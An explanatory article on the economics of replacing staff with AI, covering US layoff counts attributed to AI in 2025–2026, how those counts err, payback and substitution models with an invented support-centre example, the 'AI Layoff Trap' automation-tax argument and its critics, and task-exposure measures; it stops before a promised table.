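# Replacing staff with AI: whether the savings pay back and which roles are affected first

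## What replacing staff with AI means and how often firms report it

Replacing staff with AI means using AI to do work that employees did, so that the firm employs fewer people for that work. Firms bought machines for this purpose long before computers existed, but the current wave affects different kinds of work. Since about 2023, firms have used systems that produce text and code for office tasks such as answering customers, drafting documents and writing software, and US employers have begun to cite AI as a reason for announced job cuts.

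Economists who study the subject distinguish tasks from jobs. A task is one piece of work, such as answering a question about sick pay, and a job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do. AI systems take over tasks, and a job disappears only when most of its tasks go or when the firm divides the remaining tasks among fewer people. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, describes a large company that built AI tools on its employee handbook and benefits records. The tools now answer employees' routine questions, but no job was lost, and the human resources staff use the time for longer conversations with people about their careers.

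When AI does a task in place of a person, researchers call it automation use. In complementary use, AI helps a person who still does the task, as when a programmer reviews and corrects code the AI suggested. The same product can be used both ways, often in the same office. Exposure is a broader measure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or that people already use it for. It is not a forecast of job loss, because a highly exposed occupation may shrink or may keep the same number of workers, with each doing more work.

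A firm that needs fewer people can lay some off, leave vacancies unfilled as staff quit or retire, freeze hiring for a time, or buy less work from outside suppliers such as call centres, in which case the jobs disappear at another company. A New York bill described in National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) would define "technological displacement" to cover both eliminated positions and reductions in hours equal to a quarter or more of total workforce time within twelve months, if AI or other automation was at least a substantial part of the cause.

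Three questions often run together in public argument about all this:

- Can an AI system do the task to an acceptable standard?
- Does the firm save money by letting it? The sum has to include the software, the one-off costs of the change, and oversight cost, which is what the firm spends on people who check, correct and maintain the AI's work. The payback period is the time until yearly net savings have covered the one-off costs.
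- Does employment fall, at that firm or in the economy as a whole?

A yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. A system may do a task well but still cost more than the clerk if someone has to check every answer. A firm that saves money may cut prices, sell more and hire again. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) notes that automation and computers destroyed many millions of US jobs over the decades and created many more. Employment can also fall where AI cannot yet do the work, because managers expect that it soon will or want to spend the salary money on something else.

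### The Challenger counts

Most press reports on the scale of AI layoffs rely on Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month the firm adds up the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. Since 2023 it has tracked AI-attributed job cuts, meaning those for which the employer named AI.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 54,836 job cuts attributed to AI in 2025, about 4.5% of the 1,206,374 cuts announced that year. October accounted for 31,039 of them (Fortune, 2025), and December for 142.

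The table gives the figures for 2026. The March figures come from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* and the April figures from the exchange operator CME Group (2026). The May figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), and those for June, July and August from the firm's later releases. The October and November figures come from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The AI figures for September, and for January and February combined, are calculated by subtraction from the running totals.

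| 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 156,742 | 12,304 | 8% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
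| Year to date | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

From March to July, employers named AI more often than any other reason. The May figure was the highest since the firm began tracking the category. The monthly figures were low from August to October and partly recovered in November.

Technology companies dominated the earlier wave, but the November cuts came largely from other industries. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the firm's own release for the month, lists 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies, the most in that sector since at least 2012, and a record 5,711 at insurers. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, citing AI among its reasons. The insurer Allstate also cited AI as a factor. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a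 year earlier. One company's plan for the next four years therefore probably accounts for a large part of the month's rise, and November looks less like a broad shift than the headline suggests.

The share of announced job cuts that firms attribute to AI rose from 4.5% in 2025 to 21% in the first eleven months of 2026. The 2025 share was low partly because the federal government cut so many jobs that year. Excluding government from both years raises the 2025 share only to about 6% and hardly changes the 2026 share, so most of the growth remains. Over the same eleven months of 2026, total announced cuts were 41% lower than a year earlier.

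US employers have roughly 160 million people on their payrolls, so the 142,393 cuts would be fewer than one job in a thousand, even if all of them took place. The unemployment rate was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that she does not see AI replacing workers en masse in the labour data.

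### How the count is made, and how it errs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts job cuts when employers announce them. In its guide for traders, CME Group advises reading the figures with caution, partly because the count does not separate layoffs due soon from those planned for later. When an employer gives a range or a plan over several years, Challenger records the announced figure, so a reduction that Procter & Gamble means to spread over years can enter the count in one month. Some announced cuts never happen, and others take the form of early retirement.

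The job cuts listed by reason in the firm's tables add up exactly to the total, so each cut is counted under a single reason. In practice, companies usually have more than one reason for cutting jobs. If a company mentions weak sales, too many staff and a new AI system in one press release, whoever compiles the count must put all of its cuts under one of those reasons.

Two kinds of error follow, one that raises the count and one that lowers it. AI washing, which means naming AI as the reason for layoffs that have other causes, raises it. Chief executives may be tempted to do this because blaming AI makes them appear to be planning ahead, whereas saying the company hired too many people admits a mistake. Andy Challenger attributed the technology layoffs of 2025 to both the industry's fast move into AI and "over-hiring over the last decade". Reporters can also inflate the count. According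 to *The AI Layoff Taxonomy*, a blog post, the press treated Amazon's cut of about 14,000 corporate roles in October 2025 as an AI layoff even though its chief executive, Andy Jassy, insisted that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven".

An employer that has replaced staff with AI should be able to say which work the AI now does. Human Resources Director concluded from its interviews with Magrini and Challenger that a plan looks much like ordinary cost cutting if it doesn't specify the work being redesigned.

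New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers to give notice of mass layoffs. Since March 2025, the filing form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation", and employers that tick it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so, and none cited AI or automation. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) noted that they included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which have all discussed adopting AI tools.

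An article in National Law Review gives two possible explanations: either AI is not contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or it is and employers are not reporting it. The state added the checkbox without amending the statute, so employers may not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether AI must be the sole cause. The zero count is therefore poor evidence that AI plays no part. It suggests that companies are more willing to talk about AI in general than to name it on an official form as the cause of a layoff.

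New disclosure laws may produce better records. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law that requires extra disclosure when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, though it leaves the penalties unchanged (Littler, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, 2026). By December, three states had such rules, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026).

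The count also misses some replacement, and the size of this error is harder to estimate. An employer that stops hiring junior analysts, or lets a support team shrink as people leave, makes no announcement for Challenger, Gray & Christmas to record. Economists have to look for that kind of replacement in payroll records, including those that show how many young workers firms hire. One of the New York bills would have required larger employers to report each year on positions left unfilled because of AI. In late August 2026, supporters were still pressing the governor to sign a reporting law, the AI Labor Information Act (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

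Reduced outsourcing is similarly hard to see. Commenting on 2025, Andy Challenger said that companies under pressure generally cut vendors and outside services before their own workforces. If a bank gives its customer chat to an AI system and ends its contract with a call centre, the call centre announces the layoffs and probably gives "contract loss" as the reason. Employers gave that reason for 42,042 cuts in the first eight months of 2026. That figure doesn't separate work taken over by AI from work that went to a cheaper supplier or was no longer done.

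Vague wording also hides some cases. By August 2025, Challenger, Gray & Christmas had counted 10,375 job cuts attributed to AI that year, but its *Pharma and Finance Lead as August 2025 Job Cuts Rise 39%* (2025) lists another 20,219 under "technological update", a category for automation that may or may not involve AI. In the first eight months of 2026, the category "possibly AI" held 12 cuts. Employers seem to have become more willing to name AI, so some of the growth since 2025 is probably a change in wording. If the doubtful cases are included, the 2025 total is about 75,000, and the 2026 count is a little under twice that. Counting only cuts explicitly attributed to AI, the 2026 figure is 2.6 times the 2025 figure.

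### Cuts that pay for AI

Even a firm that honestly attributes job cuts to AI may mean either that an AI system now does the work or that it wants to spend the salaries on AI, including chips, data centres, software licences or a few expensive specialists. CBS News (2026) reported in the spring that some technology firms described their layoffs as a shift of money from labour to AI. Andy Challenger said that, whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" being replaced. In a statement that HR Dive (2026) quoted in July, he named both motives, saying that companies were "automating roles, and reallocating budgets toward new capabilities".

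Neither the Challenger count nor most lists of AI layoffs separate them. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026), for example, lists Block, Meta, Oracle and Salesforce together as companies that have publicly tied cuts to AI.

The difference between replacing staff with AI and cutting staff to fund AI matters a great deal for working out whether replacement pays, though it may matter little to the people who lose their jobs. When AI takes over the work, output should hold roughly steady, and the saving is the old wage bill minus the cost of the system and its oversight. When the firm cuts staff to fund AI, the AI hasn't necessarily taken over their work, which colleagues may absorb or the firm may drop. The saved wages finance an investment, and the return depends on what that investment earns, perhaps years later and perhaps from selling AI services to other companies. A cloud provider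 could lay off a thousand people to fund AI and make a good profit even if its AI did none of their work.

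## When replacing a worker with AI saves money: the economic models

A simple formula gives the payback period when an AI system takes over employees' work:

payback period = K / (S − A − V − E)

K is the one-off cost of the change, including severance pay and the work of connecting the AI to the firm's records. S is the wages saved each year. The yearly costs are A for AI fees, V for oversight and E for the expected cost of errors, which is the number of errors times the average cost of one. If A, V and E add up to more than S, the firm loses money every year and never recovers K.

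An invented company has 100 support agents, each paid $60,000, who together handle a million customer contacts a year by phone, email and chat. It buys an AI system that resolves 600,000 of these at $1 each (a round figure, not a market price) and lets 60 agents go. Oversight costs $0.6 million a year, 1% of the AI's contacts fail at a cost of $50 each, and the one-off costs are $2.1 million. The last column of the table shows a worse outcome, in which the AI resolves only 400,000 contacts, 3% of those fail, and the company spends $0.2 million on rehiring 20 agents.

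| Invented example, $ million | As planned | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved per year (S) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| AI fees per year (A) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Oversight cost per year (V) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expected cost of errors per year (E) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Net saving per year | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| One-off costs (K) | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Payback period | 1 year | 2.9 years |

Most of the lost saving comes from the shortfall in volume. Even with a failure rate of 1%, the shortfall would have cut the net saving by $0.9 million a year, mainly because 20 more agents would be on the payroll. The extra failures cut it by another $0.4 million. The price of the AI matters less. Halving it to 50 cents would shorten the payback period in the worse outcome only from 2.9 years to 2.3.

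The formula uses the same figures for every year, but a supplier can raise its fees, or the firm may have to change systems before the first one has paid for itself. It also leaves out revenue, so the loss of customers who dislike talking to a machine is included only if the firm counts it under E. Researchers have also measured further costs that layoffs cause among the staff who stay.

### The substitution condition

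Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, give a rule for a single task. Moving the task from an employee to an AI system lowers the firm's cost exactly when

C′ + λR′ < C + λR

C is the cost of having the employee do the task, and R is the risk that comes with the employee, such as mistakes, absence or resignation. C′ and R′ are the same quantities for the AI. The factor λ converts risk into money and is larger for a more cautious firm.

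The AI's cost includes a fixed amount for developing and training the system, which the firm divides by the number of places where it uses the system. A tool that costs $1 million a year to develop and maintain costs $20,000 per department if fifty departments use it. The firm also pays a running cost and an amount that rises with the capability the task requires. Banerjee and colleagues divide the AI's risk into unreliable output, breaches of regulation and damage to reputation, and allow the weights to differ by industry. For example, a hospital might give the most weight to breaches of regulation, and a retailer to damage to its reputation.

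In the invented company, an agent costs $6 per contact. The AI costs $2 in fees and oversight, plus 50 cents in expected losses from errors. If the agents made no errors, the company would prefer to keep them only if it counted each dollar of expected loss as more than $8. In the worse outcome, the AI costs $2.50 plus $1.50 in expected losses, and that threshold falls to about $2.30. A cautious firm may therefore reasonably turn down a system with a lower expected cost.

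The rule includes the errors that human agents make. If the agents had also mishandled 1% of contacts at $50 each, the AI's failures in the original plan would add no cost. E in the payback formula should therefore cover only errors beyond those that employees already made. Firms that log every AI mistake but never measured their staff's mistakes will tend to overstate E.

Because costs in the model rise in proportion to the share of the task each party does, the cheapest option gets the whole task. People and AI share a task only when their costs are equal or when something else, such as a legal minimum of human involvement, requires it. Most offices use both, and the model allows for this because their tasks differ in cost and risk. In the example, the AI might resolve password resets while agents deal with disputed bills.

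The condition compares running costs and leaves out the cost of switching, so a task can meet it even if the switch would take too long to pay back. It is also close to a definition, since a firm that minimises cost will choose whatever costs less once everything has been counted. It is useful as a checklist of what to count on each side. Banerjee and colleagues assume the risks and their weights rather than estimating them for any real firm.

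C′ can also change as more firms adopt AI. Fortune (2026) reported the financial firm Citadel's argument that replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than firms use now, which would raise the price of computing. Firms would stop replacing people wherever computing cost more than labour. The invented company would reach that point only if its fee rose from $1 to $4.50 per contact. Tasks that need hours of computing for each result would reach it much sooner.

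### When checking costs more than doing

Oversight cost is the part of the formula that Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider decisive. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper and recorded knowledge accumulates, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on how fast people can read, think and learn from outcomes. Combining the two gives four kinds of work:

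| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

This would explain why the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Checking a forty-page contract or a month of bookkeeping takes much longer, and the reviewer may need to be as skilled as the person who used to do the work.

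Catalini and colleagues argue that in the Runaway Risk Zone, a firm profits from using AI without checking it. Suppose the invented company could catch all its remaining failures with a further check costing $2 per contact. Each contact has a 1% chance of a $50 loss, so the check would save the company an average of 50 cents per contact, and the company skips it. If each failure also costs the customer $300 that the company never repays, the combined expected loss is $3.50 per contact. That is more than the price of the check, but the company still skips it because most of the loss falls on the customer. Liability rules that made the company pay the $300 would change its decision.

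The formula also holds V constant, but Catalini and colleagues argue that it may rise, because people learn to judge work by first doing the routine version of it. A law firm that automates what its trainees do saves their wages now but has fewer experienced lawyers to check the AI ten years later. If its rivals do the same, it can't easily hire those lawyers elsewhere.

Catalini and colleagues' forecast that the gap between doing work and checking it will widen depends on checking remaining limited by human time. For some work, ordinary software can do the checking, such as testing whether a program gives the right output or whether two sets of accounts agree. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both systems may miss the same errors, but this concern applies less to fixed tests like these. Their case is stronger for legal advice or business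 strategy, where nobody may know for years whether the answer was right. Checking is also only one of the steps that AI leaves to people, and these steps limit how much time a firm can save on a whole project.

### So-so automation

Some replacements only just meet the substitution condition. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, which *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes as technology that displaces workers without large gains in productivity.

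Automation has two opposing effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect lowers it, because machines now do tasks that people did. The productivity effect raises it, because cheaper production leads to more output, and people still do part of the work. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) calculates the change in wages as the productivity effect minus the displacement effect. In that model, more AI always raises output per worker, but it raises wages only if AI and labour are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful.

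So-so automation has the same displacement effect as more productive automation, but its productivity effect is tiny. Suppose the invented company's AI cost $5.70 per contact, all included, against $6 for an agent. The same 60 jobs would go, but the company would save only $0.18 million a year, or $3,000 for each $60,000 job, compared with $35,000 per job in the original plan. That would leave little money for lower prices, higher wages or new projects.

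One-off costs rule out many such cases. If a firm must spend $2.1 million to save $0.18 million a year, the payback period is almost twelve years, and few managers would approve that. These costs can be much lower when the firm switches on a ready-made AI service and waits for staff to leave voluntarily. If the whole change costs $0.1 million, the same saving pays it back in about seven months. So-so automation is therefore more likely when AI is easy to install.

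A firm can save a lot by automating without a large gain in productivity. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite later work in which Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that automation may especially target tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. If so, part of the firm's saving is income that used to go to those workers, and output rises by less than the firm saves.

### Why cheaper output can raise employment

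AI that makes each worker more productive may reduce or increase the number of workers, depending on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by 1%. Suppose firms pass the whole cost reduction on to buyers and wages stay the same. Let a be output per worker, Q total output and ε the elasticity.

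- Employment equals output divided by output per worker, or Q / a.
- The labour cost of one unit is the wage divided by a. With full pass-through, the price falls in the same proportion, so it varies as 1 / a.
- Demand varies as the price to the power −ε, and therefore as a to the power ε.
- Employment therefore varies as a to the power ε, divided by a, which is a to the power (ε − 1).

Suppose productivity doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, employment is multiplied by 2 to the power −0.5 and falls by 29%. With an elasticity of 1.5, it is multiplied by 2 to the power 0.5 and rises by 41%. At exactly 1, the extra sales use up the labour saved and employment doesn't change. If the firm instead keeps the whole gain as profit, prices and sales stay the same and employment falls by half.

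The best-known example of such growth is the bank teller. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) notes that the number of tellers rose after cash machines arrived, because branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and tellers moved into customer service and sales. This shows that employment can grow in a partly automated occupation, but it doesn't give the elasticity for any other occupation.

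For employment to recover, demand also has to respond more strongly to price than the formula suggests, because the company has to pay for the AI. In the invented company, 40 agents and the AI now handle the million contacts that 100 agents used to, so contacts per agent rise by a factor of 2.5. But the average cost per contact falls only from $6 to $3.90, once fees, oversight and errors are included. To bring employment back to 100 agents, a 35% price cut would have to increase volume by a factor of 2.5, which requires an elasticity of about 2.1 rather than 1. The required elasticity would be lower if the people doing the oversight counted as employees too.

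Support staff have a further problem because support is only a small part of the price of what customers buy, such as a phone plan or a sofa. If support makes up 5% of the product's cost, a 35% saving on it lowers the price by less than 2%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, sales would grow by about 3% and the company would need 41 agents instead of 40. Employment is much more likely to grow where the automated work is most of what the customer pays for, as at a translation agency or a company that writes custom software.

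A firm that lowers its price also wins customers from rivals, so its staff may grow while total employment in the industry falls. A company's report of hiring after adopting AI is therefore weak evidence about employment in the occupation.

### The AI Layoff Trap, step by step

The calculations so far take the firm's revenue as given, or let it change only with the firm's own price. Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University consider what happens when the laid-off workers were also customers.

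In one model, each of N identical firms in an industry chooses what share of its tasks to automate, and each automated task eliminates one worker's job. The firm saves the wage w and pays c for the AI, so it gains w − c per task, minus an integration cost that rises as it automates harder tasks. The firm keeps all of this saving.

Laid-off workers find new jobs or receive benefits, but these replace only part of their income, so they spend less on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use ℓ for the spending the industry loses per automated task. In one of their illustrations, workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30% of lost wages. For every $100 of lost wages, their income falls by $70 and the industry loses half of that, so ℓ is $35.

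All the firms share this loss equally. With seven firms, the one that automates bears $5 of the $35 and its rivals bear $30. It therefore compares a saving of w − c with a loss of only ℓ/N, whereas firms acting together would compare that saving with the whole of ℓ. As a result, each firm automates too much, even from the owners' point of view. The gap between how much it automates and what would be best for all the firms is proportional to ℓ × (1 − 1/N). This gap is zero for a monopolist, which bears the whole loss, and widens as the number of firms increases.

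If AI costs 30% of the wage, there are seven firms, and integration costs what the paper assumes, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although they would all earn the most if each automated 35%. By the paper's formulas, profit rises by 1.6% of the original wage bill at 65%, compared with 6.1% at 35%, so owners miss about three quarters of the gain they could have had. Workers are also worse off than they would be at 35%, because more of them lose their jobs.

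In the extreme case where integration costs nothing, a firm automates either everything or nothing. If the saving per task is also smaller than ℓ, the firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each firm does best by automating but all end up worse off than if none had. The table shows this for seven firms and a hypothetical AI that costs $75 per $100 of wages, with ℓ still at $35.

| Change in profit per $100 of wages | The six rivals keep their staff | The six rivals automate |
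|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its staff | $0 | −$30 |
| This firm automates | +$20 | −$10 |

Each firm earns $20 more by automating, whatever its rivals do, so all seven automate and each loses $10. They would have lost nothing if all had kept their staff. A promise not to automate doesn't help, because every firm gains by breaking it.

However, the Prisoner's Dilemma arises only if AI is fairly expensive. If lost demand (ℓ) is $35 per $100 of wages, the AI must cost more than $65. At the $30 Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use in their illustration, the saving is $70, twice the lost demand, and with no integration cost, full automation by everyone raises every firm's profit. The Prisoner's Dilemma is thus a kind of so-so automation, and cheaper AI removes it. The milder gap, 65% against 35%, remains whenever integration gets harder with each additional task.

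Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that "better" AI, meaning AI that produces more per task, makes things worse. Each firm then also automates to take market share from its rivals, but when all of them do so, no firm gains any. They acknowledge that buyers get more for their money in this case, and do not claim that welfare falls overall.

### The proposed tax and its alternatives

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a Pigouvian tax as a remedy, which charges someone for the harm their decision does to others. The rate per automated task is ℓ × (1 − 1/N), the part of the lost demand that falls on rivals. In the illustration, the tax is $30 per $100 of wages and cuts automation from 65% to 35%. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would help people recover more of their lost income and so reduce the tax needed later.

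Other policies fail in the model. A universal basic income and a tax on profits don't change a firm's incentive to automate one more task, because the basic income adds the same amount to spending whether or not the firm automates, and the tax takes the same fraction of profit either way. Giving workers a share of the profits narrows the gap, but no firm would choose to do so, because it would give up all of the shared profit and get back only a small part of it in extra sales.

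According to the paper's abstract, "only" an automation tax can correct the problem. Another version of the abstract, quoted in the newsletter Unpopular Front, omits "only". The softer wording fits the model better. If displaced workers recovered all their lost income through new jobs, the gap would be zero without any tax, and if they ended up earning more than before, firms would automate too little. A subsidy for each task kept by a person would also change the firm's calculation as much as a tax of the same size. Unpopular Front objects from the left that a tax is too timid and that society should coordinate investment directly.

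A tax would be hard to collect because the authorities would have to find out how many tasks each firm had automated, and firms could move the work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records and audits, along with international agreements or border charges. Even then, it would still be hard to tell a job lost to AI from one lost to weak sales, a problem that also affects the layoff counts.

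### How well the argument holds

Much depends on where the money no longer paid to workers goes. In the basic model, it leaves the industry because the owners, the AI suppliers and the engineers who install the systems spend none of it there. Economic Forces makes the general objection that every dollar of output is income to someone, who either spends it or saves it, and that savings finance investment such as data centres. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) also answers "No", arguing that AI's owners can earn billions only if prices are low enough for most people to buy what AI produces. Both posts appeared before the March version of the paper and criticised an essay by Citrini Research that imagined AI layoffs causing an economic crisis by 2028.

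Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply in part with an extension in which owners spend some of their profits in the industry. Applied to the illustration, their formula implies that if owners spent half their profits there, automation would fall only from 65% to about 61%. The fall is small because the last tasks a firm automates yield little profit after integration costs, so owners have little extra to spend, while the workers lose their full wage. But the extension still leaves out spending by the people who are paid for the integration.

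One calibration suggests that the leak in demand is small. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), extra spending by shareholders and by workers in general offsets 85.8% of the demand lost from workers exposed to AI. If profits from AI reached 10% of GDP, the remaining shortfall in demand would be about 0.04% of GDP. The paper presents these figures to indicate scale, not to estimate what has happened. If the same offset applied to the last tasks that firms automate, the gap of 30 percentage points in the illustration would shrink to about four.

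Economic Forces emphasises prices as a brake, and the trap model does include them. When spending falls, firms sell the same output at lower prices, so owners lose revenue while buyers pay less. But in the model, total spending on the industry depends only on incomes, so it doesn't grow when prices fall. This amounts to assuming an elasticity of demand of exactly 1. If the elasticity were higher, falling prices would draw spending from other industries, and the industry's firms would lose less or even gain. Falling wages are another possible brake because they reduce the saving from automation, but in the model they also reduce workers' spending and never close the gap completely.

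Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, accept that layoffs reduce demand but dispute that automating is always the best choice for a single firm. They model a region whose service firms, such as law offices and design studios, all use AI already and must decide whether to keep a full team alongside it. The team is a fixed cost, but it does better work, so the firm charges more and spends a smaller share of its sales on AI fees. As an invented example, suppose a firm keeps 90 cents of each sales dollar after AI fees with a full team and 70 cents if it automates, and the extra staff cost $200,000 a year. The team pays for itself once annual sales exceed $1 million.

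Firms all keep their teams when the market is busy and all automate when it is slack. Either state sustains itself, because the teams' wages help to keep the market busy. Where both outcomes are possible, every firm earns more in the busy market, but no firm can restore it by rebuilding its team alone. A temporary payment from firms that have automated to firms that keep their teams could therefore be enough to restore it, without a permanent tax or public money, though a full recovery may also require firms to expect it.

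The two papers also differ on ownership. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that owners who spend their profits in the industry reduce the problem. In Banerjee and Wang's model, local ownership can widen the range of conditions in which the region may get stuck, because AI fees leave the region no matter who owns the firms. That assumption fits a city that buys its AI from companies elsewhere better than it fits the United States as a whole, where many of the suppliers and their employees are located.

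A central bank could also make up for the lost demand. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model the same problem in a whole economy, where workers spend all their wages and rich owners of capital save much of their income. In their model, the spread of AI can cause a slump with high unemployment if policy does not respond, but it produces a boom if the central bank keeps the economy at full employment.

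Automation reduces the demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages. Because employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise instead. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero, which the central bank can't set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes alongside monetary policy. They do not predict a slump.

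Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also do not claim that firms are already in the trap. They write that this would take faster and larger job losses than any so far, and that their paper identifies a weakness rather than "an active crisis". Their evidence that firms are already racing to automate includes announcements such as Block's, in which an employer gives its own explanation for its layoffs. A better test would be whether profits fall during mass layoffs in industries with many competing firms, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. They name customer support, software services and the back offices of banks as places to start.

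## Which roles are exposed: task ratings, usage records and tests on paid work

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for signs of their trap in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, which employ many people in highly exposed occupations. Researchers identify such occupations by rating whether AI could speed up their tasks, counting what people already use AI for, or giving AI systems real assignments and having experts judge the results. Office work is more exposed than manual work by all three methods, but which office jobs are most exposed depends on the method.

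### Rating tasks one by one

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the exposure scores that researchers cite most, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026). They started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. Raters judged whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a worker needs for a task without lowering the quality. They used three labels:

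- **E0:** the model saves less than half the time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1:** the model alone halves the time, as in translating a text or summarising a document of medium length.
- **E2:** the model alone is not enough, but software built on top of it could halve the time, for example by searching the company's own records.

Later studies mostly use a measure called beta, which adds the share of tasks labelled E1 to half the share labelled E2. E2 tasks get half weight because a firm has to invest in extra software before it gains anything from them. The lower limit, alpha, counts only E1 tasks, and the upper limit, zeta, counts both E1 and E2 tasks in full.

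The table scores an invented support agent with five tasks. O\*NET marks some tasks as core to an occupation, and these get double weight.

| Task | Weight | Label | Value in beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write replies to complaints | 2 | E1 | 1 |
| Answer questions from account records | 2 | E2 | 0.5 |
| Change orders and issue refunds | 2 | E2 | 0.5 |
| Translate letters | 1 | E1 | 1 |
| Inspect returned goods | 1 | E0 | 0 |

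The weighted values add up to 5 and the weights to 8, so beta is 62.5%. Alpha is 37.5% and zeta 87.5%.

A task qualifies if a person with AI finishes it in half the time, so beta combines work AI could do alone with work it would help a person do. A beta of 62.5% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 62.5% of the agent's work. In one example from the raters' instructions, an allergist prescribing medication gets E2 even though a human must still make the final decision. Beta also depends heavily on the half weight given to tasks that need extra software. A job made up entirely of such tasks scores only 50%, even after suppliers have built the software and workers can do everything in half the time.

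The estimate for the whole economy depends more on the choice of measure than on any detail of the labels. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the model alone. The share was 49% if all possible software was counted in full, and 19% under beta.

Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rate the tasks. Its labels matched the human raters' about two thirds of the time, and the two sets of ratings produced top-five lists with no occupation in common. Some of the disagreement is smaller than these lists suggest. Mathematicians come first in GPT-4's ranking with a beta of 100% and are missing from the human top five, but the human raters gave them a zeta of 100%. In both sets of ratings, AI could speed up everything a mathematician does, but the ratings differ on whether that would take extra software.

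Other results are odd. Animal scientists are fifth in the human raters' ranking, and barbers score fairly high. Eloundou and colleagues attribute this to counting tasks without regard to their importance. The raters knew LLMs well, but few knew the occupations first-hand, and they usually labelled an activity without seeing which occupation it belonged to.

*AI Exposure Scores* criticises exposure scores for relying on a 2023 model, using an American list of occupations and treating tasks as separate pieces, and argues that each limit makes the others worse. The reliance on a 2023 model is now the most out of date. Raters had to assume a model that could take in 2,000 words at a time and had no facts from the past year unless the user supplied them. Current systems search the web, read long files and operate other software, so many tasks rated E2, and some rated E0, would probably be E1 today.

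### Counting what people use AI for

Usage records don't depend on guesses about what AI could do. In its Economic Index, Anthropic matches use of its AI model Claude to O\*NET tasks and separates automation from complementary use.

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combine these records with the 2023 ratings in a measure they call observed exposure. They calculate it in four steps:

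1. Keep only the tasks that the ratings say an LLM could speed up, alone or with extra software.
2. Count a task as covered if Claude's records show enough work-related use of it.
3. Give automated use full weight and complementary use half weight.
4. Average over all the occupation's tasks, weighting each by the share of working time it takes. Uncovered tasks count as zero.

Suppose the invented support agent spends 35% of the day on account questions, which companies mostly automate, and 35% on complaints and translation, where AI mostly helps a person. The other 30% goes to refunds and returns, for which the records show little AI use. Observed exposure counts the first share in full and the second at half, which gives 52.5%. If companies automated the complaint replies and translations too, observed exposure would rise to 70%, although AI would be working on the same tasks. Because the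 measure separates automation from assistance, it suits a study of replacement better than beta does.

The table compares the top and bottom of the rankings.

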